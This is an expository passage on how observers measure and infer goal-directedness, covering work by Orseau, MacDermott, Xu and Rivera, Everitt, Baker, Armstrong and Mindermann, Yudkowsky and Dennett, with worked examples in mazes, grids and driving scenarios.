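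A device in this maze reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 combinations of these, and the observer learns from experience what the device does in each. If it has met a combination *n* times and made the four moves *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ times, the probability of those moves is

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

For example, if it has met one combination five times and gone up every time, the probability is 1/56, the product of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8. The factors grow because the observer expects "up" more strongly each time. The full M_d is the product of these probabilities over all the combinations.

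An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons. It makes a best move most of the time and a mistake otherwise, and the observer doesn't know how often it makes mistakes. If every position has exactly one best move, the probability of *T* moves that include *m* mistakes is

(1/3)^m / ((T + 1) × C(T, m))

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose which of the *T* moves were mistakes. Ten perfect moves have a probability of 1/11, and ten moves with one mistake have a probability of 1/330. Guessing each move at random would give 1 in 1,048,576. M_a is the average of this probability over the four balloons.

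The table gives the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for three of the paths, so a lower number means a better prediction. In the column for equal chances, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4, so every move in a path adds ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Path | Moves | Equal chances | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 25 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 66 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
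| Random moves | 100 | 138.6 | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle could have reached the blue balloon in 36 moves but took 66, and the odds still favored the agent description by about 98,000 to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were only about 940 to 1, because a short path gives less evidence and a simple device could have produced it. The odds strongly favored the device description when the triangle ran in circles. They also favored it when the triangle turned every time it met a wall, even though an onlooker might say the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

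For the random path, Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But both descriptions predict its moves worse than giving every possible move an equal chance. The 92% means only that the device is the better of the two descriptions, since the calculation considers no others. An observer who wants to know how much the goal predicts therefore needs the comparison with equal chances as well as the final probability.

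On another path, the triangle started towards one balloon and then went to another. With a fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, its score improved to 30.3, beating the device description. Similarly, a driver who heads for the airport and turns back for a passenger's forgotten passport looks erratic to someone who assumes he has a single destination.

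The results depend on the four goals, which the researchers chose by hand. With no limit on the possible goals, an observer could find one to fit any path, so the observer would need to penalize complicated goals. The agents' mistakes are also too simple, because a wrong move is equally likely in every direction. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is open will make a series of sensible turns towards it. This test would count each turn as a separate mistake, though they all come from one false belief.

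The comparison has a deeper problem when the devices include every possible computer program. One of those programs works out what an agent with a given goal would do and then does it. Describing an agent as a device then adds only that program to the description, however long the observer watches, so the agent description can never be better by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run. That creates the opposite bias, because the penalty doesn't apply to the agents' planning, so the researchers would penalize complicated goals more heavily to compensate. They did not need either penalty in the maze.

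### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with random choice and leave out the mechanical rival. They assume that an agent with utility function U chooses action a with probability

P_β(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ_b e^(βU(b))

where U(a) is the expected utility of a, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β describes competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Of all the ways to reach a given average utility, this is the most random (it has the maximum entropy), so the observer assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does.

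The observer picks the β that best fits the agent's behaviour. For a single decision with *k* possible actions, the score is

max over β of E[log P_β(a) − log(1/k)]

where E is the average over the agent's actual choices. If there are several decisions, he adds up the terms for all of them and uses one β throughout. Over a series of decisions, U(a) also has to allow for the choices that the agent will make later.

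MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best fit is β = ln 2, which makes the predicted probability exactly 80%. The score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

(They use natural logarithms, which make it 0.19.) The score for other mice would be:

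| Moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative, in which case the agent prefers the actions with the lowest utility. Once an observer knows where the cheese is, he can predict either mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea that the score measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident. A chess player who is paid to lose and skilfully throws every game isn't losing by accident either. They add that making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance would distinguish the two mice. A forecaster has to do something like this, since he can't use the fact that the result depends strongly on winning unless he knows whether the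 player wants to win or lose.

Multiplying the utilities by 2 or adding 100 to them doesn't change the score, because β adjusts, so this measure avoids the problem that utilities caused for optimization power. An agent that can't affect the outcome scores zero. The highest possible score is the sum of log *k* over all the decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. The guide who always picks the right one of four exits scores 2 bits in each chamber, or 20 bits in all, which is also his optimization power.

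The measure can't always distinguish an agent's final goal from a step towards it. Suppose a friend is driving a passenger to the airport, and his driving affects whether the passenger catches the flight only through the time they reach the terminal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the friend scores at least as high for the best-fitting goal about arrival times as for the best-fitting goal about the flight. An observer who wants to predict the drive can therefore consider only goals about arrival times.

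#### Testing the measure near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. On three moves in ten, wind also pushes it up one square. It gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. The researchers calculated one score for the true reward and another for the best reward function that a small neural network could find.

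In the first experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and its score for the best-fitting reward fell from 26.1 to 2.9. At 90%, both were below 0.1. The score for the true reward was surprisingly low even at 10%, probably because the formula treats serious mistakes as rare, while this agent was as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move somewhere safe.

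In the second experiment, the agent always made the best move, but the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the goal grew, although it rose a little at the end. When the goal is large, more ways of behaving do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicts that behaviour better than the true goal does. Similarly, "he's driving to the short-stay car park" would predict the friend's turns better than "he's driving to the airport" if he always parks there.

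With one goal square, the reward found by the search scored lower than the true reward, which should be impossible if the network could represent the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can miss the best fit, so its result is only a lower bound.

#### What the score leaves out

To calculate the score, the observer has to try out different ways of behaving in the same surroundings, which is easy in a simulation but not on a real road. The observer also has to choose which outcomes the goal could be about. If they include the agent's own actions, anything that behaves consistently gets the highest score, because they can say that its goal is to act in that way. If they leave out the outcome the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of a goal, but don't take a low one to show that there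 is none.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is an equally good way to get cheese, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for it from one wandering about. The paper also replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse scores zero in both cases, which seems right for a forecaster, since knowing what the mouse wants wouldn't help him predict its path. But this result also confirms that the score doesn't measure how much the mouse wants something.

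Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This is Scheffler's problem of behaviour that serves several ends at once. When two mice compete for the same piece, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. They conclude that the score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Yudkowsky and Orseau et al. already accept that their measures depend on the observer. This is not a defect for prediction, because how much knowing a goal helps someone predict depends on what they already know.

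### Testing for a goal without naming it

Sometimes the observer wants to know whether a system has any goal before he guesses which. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly the best for it. The score of a policy π is

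G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies that always do the same thing in the same state. If one is chosen at random, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being picked. If a policy turns up for one in every thousand random rewards, its score is about 1,050. A variation uses *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in most states, so that the agent has to plan further ahead to do well.

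Working out these probabilities directly is rarely practical, so Xu and Rivera trained a program to guess how a policy had been generated. They created 10,000 small worlds, found the best policy for a random reward in half of them, and used random policies in the rest. If both methods were equally likely and the program gives a probability of *p* that a policy came from a random reward, the score is *p*/(1 − *p*). The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. The best policies did this less often, which makes sense because staying still seldom gets an agent to a distant reward.

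They also applied the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every word fragment in the answers to maths problems, and others to predict only one or ten fragments chosen at random. A classifier could use their internal activity to tell the copies apart, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the classifier can detect how the researchers trained the model, but not that training on fewer fragments gives a model more of a goal. Even in the small worlds, a high score suggests only that there is some goal, not what the goal is.

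### Separating effort from ability

A low score for a goal can mean that the agent isn't pursuing it or that it isn't good enough to reach it. This is the problem of the car owner who can't tell a reluctant mechanic from an unskilled one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent with what it could have done:

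(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a language model, when tested on measuring alone, measures accurately enough to build towers that average 17 cm. If its towers average only 16 cm, it scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

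Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. They often took too few measurements, although a separate task had shown that they could estimate a block's height well. Newer models may do better. The method also depends on splitting a task into parts that test all the necessary abilities. If combining the parts takes a skill of its own, a model that lacks it will seem not to be trying.

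An agent can reach its goal almost every time and still be influenced, to a lesser degree, by something else. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid. One set of grids also contained a key, but no door for it to open. On these grids, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of its attempts, and about 97% of its moves were the best available. Yet it picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

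In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. Someone who knew only the model's instructions would have given each route an even chance, but the model collected the key in 67% of its attempts. Someone who had also noticed its tendency to collect keys could have made a better forecast.

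## Inferring the goal from behaviour

When nobody states the goal, an observer has to work it out from what the agent does.

Inferring a goal from behaviour can easily become circular. Suppose a man sees his neighbour drive to the airport on Monday and concludes that he wanted to go there. On Tuesday the neighbour drives to the harbour, and the man concludes that he wanted to go there instead. Nothing could prove these conclusions wrong, because they only restate where the car went, and they don't predict where it will go on Wednesday. To learn anything, the man has to infer a goal from one part of the behaviour and use it to predict another. He could guess the destination from the first ten minutes of a drive and then see where it ends, or infer a goal from ordinary days and predict what the neighbour will do when a road closes.

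### Infants and the jumping circle

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether one-year-olds can make a prediction of this kind. Infants repeatedly watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the obstacle. In the new scene, the small circle either went straight to the large one or made the same jump as before.

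The infants looked longer at the old jump than at the new straight path. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so an infant who had only memorized the movement should have looked longer at the straight path. A control group that had watched the circle jump with no obstacle in its way looked equally long at both.

Adults who see the animation tend to say that the small circle wants to reach the other one and thinks it can't pass through the obstacle. Csibra (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argues that an infant can make the prediction without attributing any such thoughts. The infant needs only the action, the end state and the constraints of the situation, and the expectation that the action will reach that end state efficiently under those constraints. Gergely and Csibra call this the teleological stance. Infants who know any two of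 the action, the end state and the constraints can also infer the third. For example, if a screen hides the middle of the scene and the circle jumps on its way to the other circle, there is probably an obstacle behind the screen.

The infants may have known only that things that move by themselves don't usually take detours, which would make the needless jump look odd. The control group doesn't settle this, because those infants had already got used to an odd jump. Looking times also don't show whether infants can use their expectations when they act. But on either reading, the infants, unlike the man watching his neighbour, formed an expectation about a situation they had not seen.

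### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the expectation of efficient action into a calculation. The observer works out what an agent with each possible goal would probably do, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer finishes by scaling the results to add up to 1. In the researchers' mazes, a straight step or staying still has a cost of 1 and a diagonal step has a cost of √2, until the agent reaches its goal. A perfect planner would always take the path with the lowest total cost. The researchers allow for mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost is the total the agent can expect if it starts with that action. As in MacDermott and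 colleagues' measure, a higher β means a more reliable agent.

Suppose an agent comes to a wall with a gap in it. If it is heading for goal A, going round the wall costs 12 and going through the gap costs 13. If it is heading for goal B, going round costs 14 and going through costs 12. Treat this as a single choice, with β = 0.5. An agent heading for A then goes round with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

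and an agent heading for B goes round with probability

1 / (1 + e^1) ≈ 0.27

If the two goals were equally likely beforehand and the agent goes round, the probability of A is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.27), or about 70%. With β = 2 it would be 98%, because such a reliable agent would hardly ever take the longer way to B. To predict what the agent will do next, the observer weights the forecast for each goal by that goal's probability.

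#### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues compared the calculation with people's judgements. In the first experiment, 16 people were told that a dot was an intelligent alien and watched it move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped at certain points, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path, then rated how likely it was that the alien had been aiming for each goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

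The researchers tried three versions of the calculation, which differ in the goals they allow. They also tried a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards. The table gives each one's correlation with people's answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Assumption about the goal | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
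| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best version of the calculation. The difference came from a small number of trials. In some of these, the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, then moved in a way that fit goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The simple rule doesn't use the earlier part of the path, so it gave the two goals nearly equal ratings.

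The third experiment gives clearer evidence that people infer a goal and carry it over to a new case. In some paths the dot curved round a wall, and people expected it to go straight to the end from a new starting point. In others it made a similar curve with no wall, and people came to expect it to pass through the same spot again. Baker and colleagues compare this with a man's journey home from work. A small detour past the market could be chance, but if he also passes the market on the way home from the doctor's, he probably means to stop there.

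The researchers give goals with stops a lower probability at the start, so that a single small bend isn't enough evidence for a stop.

These correlations measure how closely the calculation agreed with people, not how often people were right. The participants knew they were watching something with a goal, and in the first two experiments they could see all the possible goals on the screen. No version of the calculation was best in all three experiments, so the observer also has to judge what kind of goal to expect.

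### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A few moves can be enough to tell three marked goals apart, but the problem is much harder when the goal could be anything. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this general version in AI in 2000 as *inverse reinforcement learning*. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each state, and a competent agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The observer tries to work out the reward function from the agent's policy. Economists have studied almost the same problem as dynamic discrete choice.

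Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) construct one by assigning, in each state, a reward of 1 to the action the agent takes and 0 to every other action. Under this reward function, a man who burns his toast every morning is acting optimally. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal.

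If every way of behaving maximizes some utility function, knowing that an agent maximizes one does not help us predict what it will do. This weakens a common argument for attributing goals, which relies on coherence arguments. These are meant to show that a rational agent must choose as if it were maximizing some utility function. Rohin Shah stated the conclusion in the title of a 2018 post listed on LessWrong, "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior".

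The tailor-made reward has the same fault as the conclusions about the neighbour. The observer must already know what the agent does in each state to write it down, so he can't use it to predict what the agent will do in a state where he doesn't know. The reward of zero doesn't help him predict the agent's behaviour in any state.

#### Rewards that differ only in a new situation

Even an observer who avoids tailor-made rewards has too little information. Suppose an agent can be in 10 states, with 4 possible actions in each. In every state, three probabilities determine its policy, since the fourth must bring the total to 1, so watching it for long enough gives the observer 30 numbers. But a reward for each action in each state takes 40. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what the remaining freedom looks like. If the reward r fits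 the policy, so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

for any function h of the state. Here s is the present state, a is the action, E[h(s′)] is the average value of h in the next state, and γ says how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. The new reward pays the agent for moving to states with a high h and charges it the same amount for leaving them. This is called *shaping*.

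Suppose a driver wants to reach the airport quickly, so his reward is −1 for each minute of travel. If he turns left, he reaches a bridge after 10 minutes and the airport 20 minutes later. If he turns right, he goes through a tunnel and arrives after 40 minutes. Let h be 20 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else, and let γ be 1. The observer can't tell the driver's true reward from the shaped one, because each route has the same total under both. Then the bridge closes, and signs at the end of the road direct anyone who turned left onto a ring road that takes another 40 minutes.

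| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | −10 | +10 |
| From the bridge to the airport | −20 | −40 |
| Total for turning left, bridge open | −30 | −30 |
| Total for turning right | −40 | −40 |
| Total for turning left, bridge closed | −50 | −30 |

When the bridge is open, both rewards predict that the driver will turn left. When it is closed, a driver who knows about the diversion will turn right, but the shaped reward still predicts a left turn. This is because it adds 20 for turning left and subtracts 20 only when the driver leaves the bridge, which can no longer happen. An observer who had chosen the shaped reward would have predicted every ordinary drive correctly but been wrong once the bridge closed.

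More observations of ordinary drives wouldn't help identify the goal. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), different rewards can explain the same behaviour however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result and adds that behaviour gives no information about rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

### The same choices from opposite goals

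So far the observer has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to guess both R and p.

For every planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. The opposite planner with the opposite reward therefore produces exactly the original behaviour:

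(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Take a hotel guest whom the waiter offers two drinks at a time. He chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea, coffee, water | How he chooses | Tea or coffee | Coffee or water | Tea or water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 2, 1, 0 | Takes the drink he values most | Tea | Coffee | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −2, −1, 0 | Takes the drink he values least | Tea | Coffee | Tea |
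| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Follows a fixed list | Tea | Coffee | Tea |

The waiter can offer these drinks for years without finding out which explanation is right. He can still predict the guest's next choice, because all three explanations lead to the same prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what the agent wants, and they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

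The difference matters to a waiter who wants to bring the guest his favourite drink. He should bring tea if the first explanation is right and water if the second is. If he rules out no combination of values and planner, then whatever he does, some reward that fits the guest's behaviour would make his mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Which explanation is correct also matters to a forecaster if the agent's competence is about to change. Suppose the guest hires an assistant who competently orders whatever the guest values most. The assistant will order tea with every meal if the first explanation is correct, and water if the second is.

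#### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Counting the bits needed to state a goal excludes a goal built to fit thirty coin tosses, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't exclude the anti-rational guest. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Adding two minus signs turns the competent explanation into the anti-rational one, so the two programs are almost the same length.

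The indifferent explanation may even be simpler than the true one. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to work out the policy. The indifferent planner contains the policy and hardly anything else, so no other explanation can be much shorter. A realistic account of a person needs more information, because it also has to specify which of his choices are mistakes and how bad those mistakes are. For instance, psychologists have found that people will pay a different amount for something after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's preferences would have to separate this influence from how much he likes chocolate.

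The claim about the minus signs has been proved, assuming a reasonable programming language, but the claim that the true explanation is much more complex is a conjecture. It is based on examples like the chocolate and on the failure of earlier attempts to find a simple theory of human irrationality. The proof alone shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Penalizing slow programs doesn't help either.

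### Watching the agent in different surroundings

Closing the bridge lets the observer tell the true reward from the shaped one, because the driver's next turn will fit only one of them. This suggests watching the agent in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments can be enough. According to Rawat and Rust, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. The constant does not affect the agent's choices in these models.

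This works only if the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Changing the environment can't distinguish the competent guest from the anti-rational one, because both follow the same policy in every environment.

An observer often can't change the environment. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that economists can't tell directly from past sales what people would do if it fell. They therefore used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what the owners want, and calculated how owners would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. Goals are most useful for forecasts like this one, but a wrong reward would make such forecasts unreliable.

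Economists usually narrow the possible rewards to one by assuming that they know the value of one action in every state. In the example with 10 states, this fixes 10 of the 40 numbers, and the observer's 30 are enough to work out the rest. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a similar rule to pick a single reward from all those that fit. However, Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the estimated reward can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions for a new policy.

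Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so a forecaster may not need to find the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea to games in which one player responds to another. A single observed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover the responding player's exact reward. The paper therefore looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one, which is enough to predict those responses.

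### Allowing fewer goals

The tailor-made reward is given for the agent's actions, so an observer can exclude it by considering only goals about outcomes, as the definition of a success criterion requires. Suppose a driver moves back and forth between two car parks all day, though he could stay in either. If he preferred one, he would stay there. The only ranking of the two car parks that fits his behaviour rates them equal, and so predicts nothing.

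*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the exact condition under which behaviour reveals a reward that depends only on the state. The observer can recover it, up to a constant, if and only if constant functions are the only functions Φ for which

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

is the same for every action available in s. In other words, the agent's actions must make enough difference to where it goes next. A driver with two car parks meets the condition. If he stays, the next state is the present one, and if he moves, it is the other. The expression can be the same for both actions only if Φ is equal at the two places. A tram driver on a single line doesn't meet it, because whatever he does the next stop is the same. Watching him therefore gives no information about which stop he would like to reach.

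The result assumes that the agent makes mistakes in the way Baker and colleagues describe, and that the observer knows exactly how often the agent chooses each action. It also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the state includes where the driver was an hour ago, "being in a different car park from an hour ago" is an outcome, and a goal fits his behaviour again.

Another option is to prefer rewards that are zero almost everywhere, such as 1 for arriving at the airport and 0 for everything else. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) takes this approach. It starts from a lemma that for each way of assigning values to the states at every time except the last, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal and gives the states those values. Many rewards therefore fit the same policy. A preference for rewards with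 few non-zero entries can pick one of them, and it will be the right one if the agent cares about only a few things, unlike a driver who minds every minute and likes the sea view.

### Assuming competence

Most methods assume that the agent tends to choose what is better for it, which means that β is positive in Baker and colleagues' formula. This assumption rules out zero reward everywhere for an agent with regular preferences, because an agent with no rewards or costs would choose at random. It also rules out the anti-rational guest. In the wall example, an observer with β = 0.5 gave goal A a probability of 70% after the agent went round the wall. With β = −0.5, the observer would have given it 34%.

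Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make this assumption all the time and often agree about what others want, but they argue that people don't learn the assumption from observation. They call it a *normative assumption* because it concerns what counts as acting reasonably.

A general assumption of competence can still mislead, because people's mistakes are often systematic. Suppose a student misses an early lecture ten weeks in a row. If an observer thinks that a student who wanted to attend would accidentally miss each lecture 10% of the time, independently of the others, ten misses have a probability of one in ten billion. The observer will conclude that the student doesn't want to attend. But the student may want to very much and oversleep every time because he underestimates how tired he will be. Some researchers list particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead,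 and infer the bias and the preferences together, which works if the actual bias is on the list.

The assumption is safest for things that people do well, such as getting around the places where they live. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want, including how they weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. The same method would be riskier for pensions, where many people put off decisions that they later wish they had made.

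Sometimes the observer knows the goal from the situation and can infer something else, such as the person's beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite, the researchers assumed that the server wants to win the game. They could then infer from where he aimed his serves what he believed about his chances with each direction. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the beliefs can explain a strange serve by either one.

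### Knowing how the agent works

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the observer can settle the question by looking inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and let Bob take the pot, but she calls, so the better hand will win.

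If Alice calls because she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. But she might be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a big hand. In that case, she has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens, and she calls because she expects to lose. The two goals are exact opposites for this hand, but both lead her to call.

Now suppose Alice is a computer program that someone can read. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first looks like a program that plays for money, and the second like one that plays to lose. But the reader is relying on labels, and will get the goal wrong if the programmer gave the name "chance of winning" to a number that measures something else. A human Alice's brain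 has no labels, so somebody would first have to find out what its activity stands for.

A friend could find out what Alice wants by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. In a hand she knew she would win, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted love. The test works because both versions of Alice are competent and differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. It would fail if Alice were trying to lose money but were anti-rational about it, because she would behave exactly like the Alice who wanted to win.

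Knowing where an agent came from can also help. A passenger who saw the driver enter "airport" into the satnav has good evidence of the destination before the car moves. Natural selection gives some reason to assume that living things are competent at pursuing their goals, since an animal that wanted food but systematically avoided it would soon starve. But natural selection is a poor guide to exactly what an animal wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. People who use contraception are one example.

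### A machine with no known purpose

An observer can sometimes tell that something serves a goal without knowing what the goal is. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined landing on an alien planet and finding a chrome machine. Its cables are flexible, high-temperature superconductors carrying large currents, and its dozens of gears turn quickly and mesh perfectly. He has no idea what the machine is for, but he concludes that somebody designed it.

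This seems to conflict with his own account of optimization, which measures how high an outcome comes in a ranking. With no idea what the aliens want, he has no ranking to use. He answers that the parts solve smaller problems that come up with many different goals. Hard metal keeps its shape, which is useful to anyone who wants a device to keep doing the same thing. Gears carry force from one place to another, and most randomly shaped wheels would jam or fly apart. He can judge how well a gear carries force without knowing what the force eventually moves.

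The argument assumes that the aliens' goals have some order. If they wanted something different at every moment and in every place, with no pattern, a durable machine would be of no more use to them than a heap of dust. Yudkowsky accepts this. He thinks observers always start with some expectation of order, even when they believe they have no hypothesis. If he saw the aliens repeatedly make cheesecakes in different places, he would conclude that they like cheesecake, not that it was a coincidence.

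Several readers objected that he was really relying on his knowledge of what nature produces unaided. A heap of rubbish looks unnatural to us only because we know a lot about nature on Earth, and an alien who took it for a machine would be wrong. Rounded grains of sand on a beach might look carefully made to a visitor who had never heard of waves. One reader pointed out that a perfect twelve-sided salt crystal, though very simple, would be strong evidence of a maker, because salt naturally forms cubes.

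These readers are right that well-made parts are not enough. By Bayes' rule, the evidence for a designer depends on a ratio:

P(machine | someone designed it) / P(machine | nothing designed it)

Yudkowsky's argument about gears and metal concerns the numerator of this fraction, while the denominator comes from knowledge of nature. If meshing gears grew on the planet like crystals, finding some would be no evidence of a designer. Even a small denominator doesn't have to imply a mind. As other readers noted, evolution has produced gears and electrical conductors on Earth without any intelligence, so the explorer should be more confident that something selected the parts for their effects than that someone planned them.

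Another reader pointed out that even the smaller goals are guesses. Bombs are machines meant to fly apart, so gears that hold together aren't necessarily a sign of good design. The explorer can test such a guess like any other goal, by predicting something he hasn't yet seen. If the gears are there to carry force, a gear in an unopened part of the machine should mesh with its neighbours, and so should any gear the aliens install to replace a broken one.

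## Whether a goal that predicts also explains

A goal can predict an action without causing it, just as a barometer predicts a storm. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, and his sister predicts from this that he will cycle to work on Monday. He does cycle, but only because his car won't start. She was right about his goal and about what he would do, but the goal doesn't explain why he cycled.

To predict that he would cycle, his sister needed only a reliable link between what he wants and what he does. To say that he cycled because of the goal, she would also have to show that the goal made a difference, meaning that he would have travelled some other way without it. That Monday it made no difference, because he would have had to cycle even if he had been happy with his weight. Philosophers and economists disagree about what it takes for a goal to make a difference, and some think that enough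 successful prediction is sufficient to show that it does.

### The three stances

Daniel Dennett comes closest to that last view. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. The player could take any of three approaches, which Dennett calls stances.

| Stance | How the player predicts the move | What can make the prediction wrong |
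|---|---|---|
| Physical | Traces the electrical effects of his own move through the circuits, using the laws of physics | An error in his measurements or calculations |
| Design | Follows the instructions in the program | A breakdown |
| Intentional | Works out the best move, given the computer's goals, the rules and the information it has | A breakdown, a weakness in the program, or his own failure to find the best move |

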